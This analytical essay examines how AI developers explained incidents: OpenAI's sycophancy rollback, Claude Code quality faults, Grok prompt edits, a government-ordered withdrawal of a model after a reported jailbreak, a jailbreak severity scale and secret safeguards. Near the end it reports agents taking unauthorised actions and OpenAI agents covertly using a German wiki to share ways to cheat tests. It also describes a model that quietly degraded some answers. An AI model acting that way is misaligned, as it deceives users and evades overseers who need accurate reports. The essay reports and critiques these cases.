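OpenAI's answer was the most candid. Before the launch, it ran its usual offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Both gave good results, but some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the test results. It went with the test results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

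This answer is useful because it identifies a decision that OpenAI could have made differently. It also reflects worse on OpenAI than a missing test would have, since the company had a warning and overruled it. That probably makes the account more believable, because a company has little reason to invent a story that makes it look worse.

Anthropic gave a different explanation for each change. Its tests had shown that medium effort made Claude slightly less intelligent, and it had accepted the loss in return for speed. It had tested the word limits for several weeks without finding a problem, but broader tests during the investigation showed a 3 percent drop in one evaluation. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Many of Anthropic's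 staff were also using a different version of Claude Code from the public one.

Anthropic called the idle session a "corner case". In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) wrote that he had 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. He is one heavy user, but his habits suggest that Anthropic misjudged both how people use its product and how to test it.

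xAI largely skipped the question. In July it described its normal procedure, in which it tests a new model, connects it to Grok and then tests the combination, including the system prompt. It did not say whether anyone had run those tests on the update of July 7. If they had, the tests failed, and if they hadn't, somebody had again changed Grok's instructions without the checks that xAI had promised in May.

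### Seven weeks of complaints

Anthropic's postmortem appeared seven weeks after the first change, which many users thought was far too late. LeadDev accused the company of silence, which is a little unfair, because Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting in a dialog box inside Claude Code, and Boris Cherny, who leads the product, had replied to complaints online. He said the company had lowered the setting because users thought Claude was using too many tokens, the units of text that count towards their limits (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

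His explanation did not fit all the complaints. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that he had set the effort to maximum and that Claude Code still ignored instructions and repeated mistakes. The bug could have caused this, but a lower default could not. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, had analysed her own records and concluded that Claude was reasoning less. Cherny replied on the forum Hacker News that Anthropic had started hiding Claude's reasoning from view and that this was "a UI-only change". That may well have been true, but Anthropic later wrote that a change in how it displayed reasoning, apparently the same one, had hidden the bug from its own engineers.

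Anthropic wrote in its defence that it had started investigating in early March and that the first reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. Its own use of the product and its tests did not reproduce the faults at first, and it took more than a week to find the cause of the bug. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, also quotes the company rejecting the charge that it had not been transparent, saying it had documented the causes "in full".

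This is a good reason for not naming the bug in March, but it doesn't explain the rest of the delay. Anthropic had chosen the lower effort setting itself, so it had nothing to reproduce, and users began complaining soon after the change. It had reversed that setting by April 7 and fixed the bug by April 10. Yet on April 14 Fortune reported that the company had declined to answer its specific questions on the record, and the full explanation came nine days later. Anthropic may have wanted to publish one complete account, but it could still have issued an interim statement saying that it had found one fault and was looking for others, so that users knew their own code was not necessarily to blame. Jethwa similarly said that developers want an acknowledgement during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause.

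The wait affected how people read the postmortem. Several users told Anthropic that they felt "gaslit". One thanked the company for the document but doubted that it had fixed everything. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, welcomed the effort but thought that "a month to get this out is crummy." These reactions may not be typical, because angry customers are more likely to post than satisfied ones. But they show that a detailed account may fail to persuade people who have already heard a different one from the same company.

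OpenAI avoided most of this by publishing quickly. It put out a post with little detail while it was completing the rollback and a detailed one three days later, so users had little time to hear a wrong explanation. The fault in its model was also much easier to see.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check very little of OpenAI's account. Anyone could confirm that ChatGPT had stopped flattering people, but only OpenAI could see the reward signals, the A/B results or the testers' comments. Outsiders even had to guess what the Sunday-night patch changed. Willison suspected that OpenAI had removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and he decided to believe it because the company had not denied it. That November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish the system prompts of their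 leading models, while Anthropic and xAI published at least some of theirs.

Claude Code users were better placed because the tool leaves records on their own machines. Laurenzo had examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). She found that Claude had moved from reading widely before an edit to editing almost at once. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) judged that her findings closely matched the causes Anthropic identified, although the postmortem did not confirm all her findings. She placed the start of the decline in late February, but Anthropic's first change came on March 4, so either her estimate was slightly off or something else was also wrong.

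Other outside measurements are harder to use. Kennedy's team reported a 47 percent fall in the quality of Claude's code. The security company Veracode found almost no difference between Anthropic's newest model and an older one, with vulnerabilities in 52 percent and 51 percent of coding tasks respectively. Anthropic had traced the faults to the software around the model, so a comparison of models could easily have missed them.

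Nobody outside Anthropic could check its motives. Many users suspected that it was short of computing power and had made Claude think less to save money. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but said it never intentionally degrades its models. Taken literally, that is compatible with the postmortem, since the company changed a setting in the product without changing the model, but a user who got worse answers would not care much about the distinction. Anthropic also gave two reasons for deleting old reasoning, a faster restart and a lower cost to the user. One commenter on Hacker News thought speed was an excuse for cutting costs, though both motives could have been real.

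xAI made the boldest offer of verification. In its May statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*, it promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review "every prompt change". This allowed outsiders to do two useful things.

Reporters could spot new instructions and test their effects. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on July 8 that xAI had told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under several of its past prompts. By July 11, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), its answers had moved right on more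 than half of the questions and left on about a third. Because the reporters asked the same questions under each prompt, they could connect the shift to xAI's edits with some confidence.

Outsiders could check only what xAI chose to publish. On July 10, Willison read the public prompts and guessed that two lines had caused the antisemitic posts, one about media bias and another that allowed "politically incorrect" claims. Two days later, he reported that xAI had blamed different lines, which had never appeared in the public files. Willison (2025) noted that xAI updated those files by hand and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically. Gruber (2025) was harsher, writing that publishing the prompts had been xAI's main "trust us" argument after May, but "Turns out they don't publish all of them."

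Automatic publication would have solved that problem if it captured all the text the model received, including anything upstream code added, but it would not have explained everything Grok did. In April 2025 The Decoder found that Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other control. When somebody asked for openness about those controls as well, Babuschkin replied "Good point". In July users caught the new Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* pointed out that the published prompt did not tell it to do this. Even when a published prompt shows that a developer gave an instruction, the developer may therefore have influenced the model in other ways too.

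### Were the promises kept?

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when its metrics looked good. It also admitted two communication mistakes: it had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes had contained too little information. It said it would announce even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations. It set no deadlines and did not offer to report on its progress.

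There is little evidence on whether OpenAI kept its promises. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of high levels of deception, as its promise about launches required. But that is one decision, 16 months later, about a major model. OpenAI would be more tempted to approve a small update that users seem to like, as it did in April 2025. Outsiders can compare the release notes with changes they notice in ChatGPT, but not with changes too subtle to notice, which are the ones OpenAI had newly promised to announce.

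Anthropic kept one promise immediately by resetting all subscribers' usage limits on April 23. This was sensible because the bug had used up people's allowances, though it could not restore the time they had lost. Anthropic also opened an X account, ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions. Its other commitments are internal. More staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and Anthropic will test every system prompt change broadly and gradually release changes that might make Claude less intelligent. Outsiders can judge these commitments mainly by whether similar faults return.

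InfoQ did report one apparent breach. A Reddit user said that Claude Code's prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which is not the word limit Anthropic had described, so the company may have removed the limit and left an older instruction in place. Anthropic could settle such questions by publishing the prompt, but it publishes only those for the Claude website and mobile apps. Its postmortem also did not promise to tell users each time it changed Claude Code's prompt, which one critic quoted by InfoQ had requested.

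xAI's record is the weakest. In May 2025 it had promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock. In July the faulty update went out at 11 p.m., staff noticed the bad replies the next morning, and xAI switched Grok off at 3:13 p.m. A group of US lawmakers wrote in Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour. They asked which of the checks promised in May xAI had actually introduced, and requested an answer by August 11. In its July statement xAI had said that it had already added monitoring systems and new steps before release, but it did not describe either.

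xAI did publish prompts for a while. When it corrected Grok 4's habit of searching for Musk's views in mid-July, it posted the changes on GitHub, as Willison (2025) recorded. The researcher DiResta, in *We’re all trying to find the guy who did this*, had warned in May that the policy might prove to be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon". In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat products. By September 2026 xAI had not updated its public prompt files since November 18, 2025, although it was still updating other projects on the same GitHub page. It may have left Grok's prompts alone for almost ten months, but that seems unlikely for a company that had changed them several times in July 2025 alone.

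## Who may order a withdrawal, and how should the order be justified?

xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic could explain the faults in their products from the inside, because their own staff had made the decisions. In June 2026 Anthropic had to explain a withdrawal that it had not chosen and thought unjustified, while the government that had ordered it said very little in public.

### Eighteen days in June

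Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was open to everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. On Thursday night, it told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

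The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* describes about 24 hours of persuasion, which is hard to fit between Amazon's call on Thursday night and the order that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday.

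Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter. He used export control law to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that kept calling Fable 5 that evening, and the calls stopped working at 9:59 p.m.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 partners, all US companies or federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

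### What Anthropic told its customers

Anthropic's first statement did the basic job of a holding statement, but it left out several things that customers could have used.

Anthropic's statement gave no time for the cutoff. Willison had read it and still had access at 9:01 p.m., almost an hour before the model stopped responding to him. If customers had known they had that hour, they could have used it to save their work or switch models. Anthropic also didn't explain why an order about foreigners had to affect Americans. Many readers could probably guess the reason, but the company didn't describe the problem of checking nationality until June 30.

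A more serious omission was the earlier contact with the government. Anthropic gave the time of the letter but did not mention the 1 p.m. call or the request to take the models down voluntarily. Customers heard about the request the next day from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who posted on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

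Anthropic also argued selectively. On June 12, it wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, though it conceded that somebody probably would. It didn't mention that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one, which Anthropic had disclosed at launch, according to InfoQ (2026). Readers were then trying to judge how safe the model was.

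Anthropic then changed its statement without marking the change. In the version that Willison copied that night, Anthropic said it had reviewed "the report". It now says it reviewed "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive". The new wording is more honest because it shows that Anthropic was guessing which document the government had relied on.

Anthropic appears to have broken its promise to share more details within 24 hours. By October it had added none to the statement. When Bloomberg asked about Lutnick's letter, around June 16, a spokesperson referred it to the same statement, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company told reporters about its meetings with officials, and people close to it gave many details anonymously, but customers had to gather this information from news reports. Anthropic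 gave its own full account on June 30.

It may have gone quiet because it was negotiating, which would be a good reason. Even so, it could have posted two sentences on June 13 saying that talks had begun and that it could not discuss them.

The statement also had two audiences. Customers needed practical information, while officials, whose agreement Anthropic needed, saw a post that dismissed Amazon's report. Axios reported that this made the situation worse. A short notice for customers and a separate post for the objections would have served both groups better.

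### The government's reasons

The government gave no official explanation when it acted, as a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Liccardo noted about a week later. The public learned the wording of Lutnick's letter from reporters who obtained copies. He wrote that, "until further notice," Anthropic had to apply for a licence before giving any foreign person access.

Two news agencies described the letter differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, in a story carried as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that he acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Both accounts are defensible, because Lutnick did warn of an unacceptable risk of this kind, as Freifeld reported, but didn't explain how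 the models created it. Unacceptable risk is the test in the export rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the rule he cited concerns users from a defined set of countries, while his order covered foreigners from any country.

Unnamed officials gave other reasons. On June 12, one told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Another told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*) that Anthropic's reckless response had led to the order. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak.

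Sacks gave the fullest public justification. In his post, described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that the administration had acted "reluctantly", that it wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court." He presented this second-hand account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, and nobody at Commerce confirmed it.

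These reasons imply different ways to end the suspension. Anthropic could fix an unpatched jailbreak if that was the danger, but could only wait if the government needed time to protect its own systems. Unlike a jailbreak of Fable 5, a fear that foreign spies would obtain the models explains why Lutnick also stopped Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to partners that Anthropic trusted. The White House said it had recently learned that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to Mythos, which Anthropic then revoked.

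Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau at Commerce, seems to have been the first official to answer questions in public. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a congressional hearing in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

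### Justified, disproportionate or retaliatory?

Supporters of the order could point to Anthropic's own warnings. In April it held Mythos back from general release because the model was so good at finding security flaws, and Sacks said the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. If a trusted partner with billions invested in the company reports that the safeguards on such a model have failed, officials can't spend a month studying the claim. A short suspension then seems to do little harm compared with the risk. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened".

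This argument depends on what the bypass had unlocked. Officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the findings justified. Anthropic had given her the report, so her view may not be representative, but hardly anyone else who spoke publicly had seen the evidence.

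Other security experts thought the order would do more harm than good. By Sunday evening, more than 40 had signed an open letter led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Reuters later counted over 80. The signatories argued that losing Fable 5 would hurt defenders more than attackers and that other leading models had the same weakness. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that such controls could also bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign.

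Lutnick could have issued a narrower order that gave Anthropic a deadline to block the reported bypass and threatened to suspend the model if the company missed it. That would have been reckless if attackers could already use Fable 5 to break into banks, but clearly better if they could get the same help from a dozen other models.

The suspicion of revenge arose because the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the order was linked to that dispute. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth linked them, writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move" to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether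 the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that in August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic as a violation of the company's constitutional rights. The ruling concerned another department, so it does not prove anything about Lutnick's motives. There is also some evidence against revenge, since the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners in the same month and lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks. The order was probably not simply retaliation, but people who suspected it was could cite a cabinet member's statement.

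Lutnick confused the matter further in September. When asked whether he trusted Amodei, he told Axios that the administration trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." He may have meant the security work, but to a sceptic it would sound as though the company had regained favour by obeying.

### How Anthropic explained the return

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) was much better than the June 12 statement. Anthropic named Amazon as the source of the report and admitted that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact it had left out on June 12. It also listed eight models, including its small Haiku 4.5, that could produce the same demonstration. Outsiders could not repeat these tests without the report, but they could see what Anthropic had compared.

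Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The notice matters because Anthropic had hidden some of Fable 5's safeguards from users between June 9 and 11.

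Anthropic disclosed that its new classifier would flag even more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Its classifiers have a "safety margin", which means that they deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones, and the company had already made this margin unusually large for Fable 5. It didn't say how many more harmless requests the new classifier would flag. This omission matters because a programmer who sends 200 requests a day would barely notice one extra false positive in a thousand but would be annoyed by one in twenty.

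Anthropic still maintained that the reported technique involved only routine defensive work. If so, the classifier gave users more false positives while adding very little safety, and it looks partly like a concession made to get the model back. Anthropic didn't describe it that way, and may have thought the extra caution was worthwhile anyway.

It also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is in tension with the testimony of Kessler, who had named CAISI as the place where Commerce assesses such risks. Both claims can be true, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model. CAISI could have settled the question by publishing a summary of what it found and when.

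The notice disclosed less about the terms of the deal. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic described similar commitments as a deeper collaboration but did not mention that the controls could return, which a business needed to know when deciding whether to rebuild its software around Fable 5.

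### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting a four-criteria severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on one narrow target | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
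| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

In a later post, Anthropic turned these into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level and may raise it, for instance if there is no quick repair, but may not lower it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

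Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to the flaw then, when no other tool could find it, the model would have received a serious rating. Today it would get CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass that Amazon reported would presumably also be CJS-0, since other models could produce the same results. So Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, and the scale supports its side. That is a reason for caution, although Amazon's part in the drafting lessens the concern. The scale is still useful because it would have replaced a quarrel about attitudes with the testable question of whether an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

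Severity scoring also affects what a developer should publish. A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is already public. An announcement that carelessly reveals the technique could therefore make a jailbreak more severe.

The jailbreak severity scale does not specify who may order a withdrawal. Anthropic promised to start deploying mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but *Redeploying Fable 5* names no severity level at which the company would withdraw a model or accept an order to do so.

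### Why procedure matters to people who lose

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who thought that the police and courts had used fair procedures were more likely to regard them as legitimate, and this mattered more than whether they had got the result they wanted. In his later work, Tyler emphasised a chance to be heard, neutral and consistent rules, respectful treatment, and motives that people can trust. Giving reasons helps with neutrality and trust, because people can check whether a rule or a grudge produced the decision.

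Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed dozens of studies in 1996 and found that fair procedures make the most difference when the outcome is bad. This is encouraging for anyone announcing a withdrawal, since the outcome is bad for almost every user.

Developers often have no time to hear objections before an emergency withdrawal. An experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) suggests that hearing them afterwards is still worthwhile. They let some students comment on a work target before it was set, some only afterwards and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke when it was too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did.

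Later field tests had mixed results. In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues had police officers use a fair-procedure script at randomly chosen roadside breath tests, and drivers who heard it had a higher opinion of the police. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford ran a similar test in Scotland, and drivers in the experimental group were less satisfied. In a 2017 review, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that perceptions of fairness are associated with obeying the law, but found little proof that changing official behaviour causes people to comply.

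Moderation on Reddit is a closer comparison. Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert (2019) examined 32 million posts and found that users who received an explanation when moderators removed a post were less likely to have later posts removed. The moderators did not choose at random who received explanations, so other differences between the users may explain part of this result.

None of this research concerns AI models, and losing access to a chatbot is quite different from getting a speeding ticket. In 2005, Robert MacCoun also raised an ethical concern: a procedure that merely feels fair can make people accept a bad decision. Anyone who orders a withdrawal therefore needs good reasons for it, in addition to treating the people affected with respect.

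### The order against these conditions

The weakest point of Lutnick's order was that it did not rest on rules known in advance. Ten days earlier, the White House had set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release, and had expressly avoided licensing. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned launch, and a source close to the company said the government did not object. Fable 5 had not crossed any published limit. An unnamed official told Axios only after the order that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

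It is uncertain whether Commerce had the power. Export law covers the transfer of technology, and a user who sends Fable 5 a question never receives its weights. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible but that standards were missing. *Harvard Law Review*'s essay called it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer from the model as a release of its technology. Kessler told Congress that he expected the government to develop more rules on releasing advanced models. For now, he pointed to the voluntary system and said companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow it. Until those rules exist, companies don't know what would trigger an order.

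The two sides agreed on more than their dispute suggests. In an essay published days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that a third-party assessment found too dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He objected to an order made without an assessment, a standard or any check on the government's motives.

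The government gave Anthropic a legal category as its reason and gave the public no official reason. It did somewhat better at hearing objections. Officials spoke to Amodei before the letter and met his technical staff almost daily afterwards. But those same officials had made the decision, and customers could object only by suing, as Legion Legaltech did on June 23.

Four members of Congress from both parties identified most of these gaps within a week. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they put twelve sets of questions to Lutnick, asking which tests the order was based on, whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what would have to happen before access could return, and who would decide.

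Lutnick could have answered the last two questions in the order without revealing anything useful to an attacker. An emergency order could also name the kind of danger, expire after two weeks unless an official renews it with written reasons, and go to a reviewer who had no part in the decision. Such an order would have taken perhaps an hour longer to write. Secret evidence doesn't rule out these steps, since a cleared reviewer can read it, and the four lawmakers offered to meet in a classified setting.

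### When a company decides alone

A developer doesn't need a statute to withdraw its own model, but it seldom meets all three conditions. WizardLM 2 broke one of Microsoft's rules, and Microsoft said so. Meta gave no reason for removing Galactica. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users complained, which shows that it was listening, but users shouldn't have to complain loudly and in large numbers to get a hearing.

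Anthropic has done more than most developers to publicise its rules. After Fable 5 returned, it published long lists of the security tasks that its classifiers should block (such as ransomware), might block, or should allow (such as debugging). It asked for criticism by email and opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks. But neither post offered ordinary users a way to contest a particular block.

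Companies also have a conflict of interest that a clear explanation can't remove. Anthropic earned money every day Fable 5 stayed available and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its view that the bypass was minor would have needed checking even if it was correct. The administration was in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's blacklisting, and Amazon, which had accused Anthropic, was also its investor and supplier. CAISI was the closest to a neutral expert, but it belongs to the department that issued the order, and the public knows its opinion of the safeguards only from Anthropic.

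## When is secrecy justified, and what does it cost?

Three days before the government's order, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a restriction that users couldn't see. If someone asked for help building advanced AI, the model could give a deliberately weakened answer without any notice to the user. When Anthropic withdrew the model, it left out facts that customers could have used, but customers at least knew that the model had been withdrawn.

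A developer can hide the technical details of an intervention, its cause, or the fact that it happened. Keeping the technical details secret does little harm to most people, because few users need to know which line of code failed. People who don't know the cause can't judge whether the decision was reasonable or whether they should check their own work. If they don't know about the intervention, they also can't ask what caused it.

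Keeping an intervention secret does less harm when nobody outside the company relied on what was stopped. After its agents took unauthorised actions, Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks and announced this only later, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. No customer lost anything, but Anthropic had earlier argued that it saw no immediate need to pause as long as its safeguards held. Until it announced the pause, anyone weighing that argument lacked a relevant fact.

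### The invisible limits on Fable 5

Anthropic disclosed the hidden restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page system card (a document of safety information about a model). Fable 5 visibly passed requests about hacking or biology to an older model. For requests about cutting-edge AI development, including designing the systems that train large models, Anthropic wrote that the intervention was "not visible to the user" and would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Even someone who had read the system card therefore couldn't tell whether a particular answer had been weakened.

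Anthropic later explained why in a post that Willison (2026) copied in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard by watching when it reacts, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests, and this had let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

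The argument is coherent, and making the safeguard visible did have a drawback. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers, which means more harmless work would be flagged by mistake.

Researchers objected that they should be told when a tool won't do what they ask. In a post quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade research answers without telling the user. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, told his followers that Anthropic had suddenly undermined his work.

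Their objection applies to far more than three requests in every 10,000. A researcher who gets bad code from Fable 5 can't tell whether the idea is poor, the model is incapable or Anthropic has interfered, and so might abandon a good approach. Secrecy also hides the safeguard's mistakes. Users it wrongly flags don't know to complain, so only Anthropic could check its own claim about false positives.

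Anthropic gave other reasons for the restriction itself. Its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with its models, and it told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, thought the policy would concentrate power, because Anthropic could still use its best model for its own AI research. Even if Anthropic was right to restrict the model, its two reasons support refusing requests, and an open refusal would have denied the chip designers the same help, so only the worry about probing supported the secrecy.

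Anthropic backed down on Wednesday, June 10, the day after the release. It said that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly go to its older model Opus 4.8, and software using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize," the company told reporters. The correction was good because Anthropic also explained the reasoning behind its mistake, so people could judge whether it had weighed the right things. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

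### Reasons for keeping quiet

Some of the reasons developers give for secrecy are good, but each justifies withholding only certain information for a limited time. A developer may have a sound reason to withhold a detail about a rollback or withdrawal but no reason to hide that it happened.

| Reason | What it can justify hiding | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Unfixed flaw | Technical details, and briefly the location of the flaw | Until the repair works or an agreed date arrives |
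| Open investigation | A suspected cause | Until the evidence supports it, with updates meanwhile |
| Other people's privacy | Names, conversations, identifiable footage | Permanently |
| Legal exposure | Opinions about fault and liability | Until lawyers have checked the wording |
| Government order | Whatever the order lawfully covers | Until the order ends or a court lifts it |
| Embarrassment | Nothing | No time at all |

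Disclosure carries legal risk, since a plaintiff can quote an apology in court. But a company can tell people what happened to them without saying whether it was negligent, and lawyers should be able to check such a notice in a day or two. A government order can restrict what a developer says more than this legal risk does, though in June Anthropic was free to announce that it had received one and did so within hours.

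Embarrassment is hard to identify as a motive for secrecy because nobody gives it as a reason. Two useful tests are whether the company is equally secretive about facts that make it look good, and whom the secrecy protects. OpenAI did badly on both over DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming. For roughly two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used the wiki as a message board to share ways to cheat on tests. They made more than 15,000 edits, and in June the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages.

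OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than the accusation. It also argued that the industry did not yet have "a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

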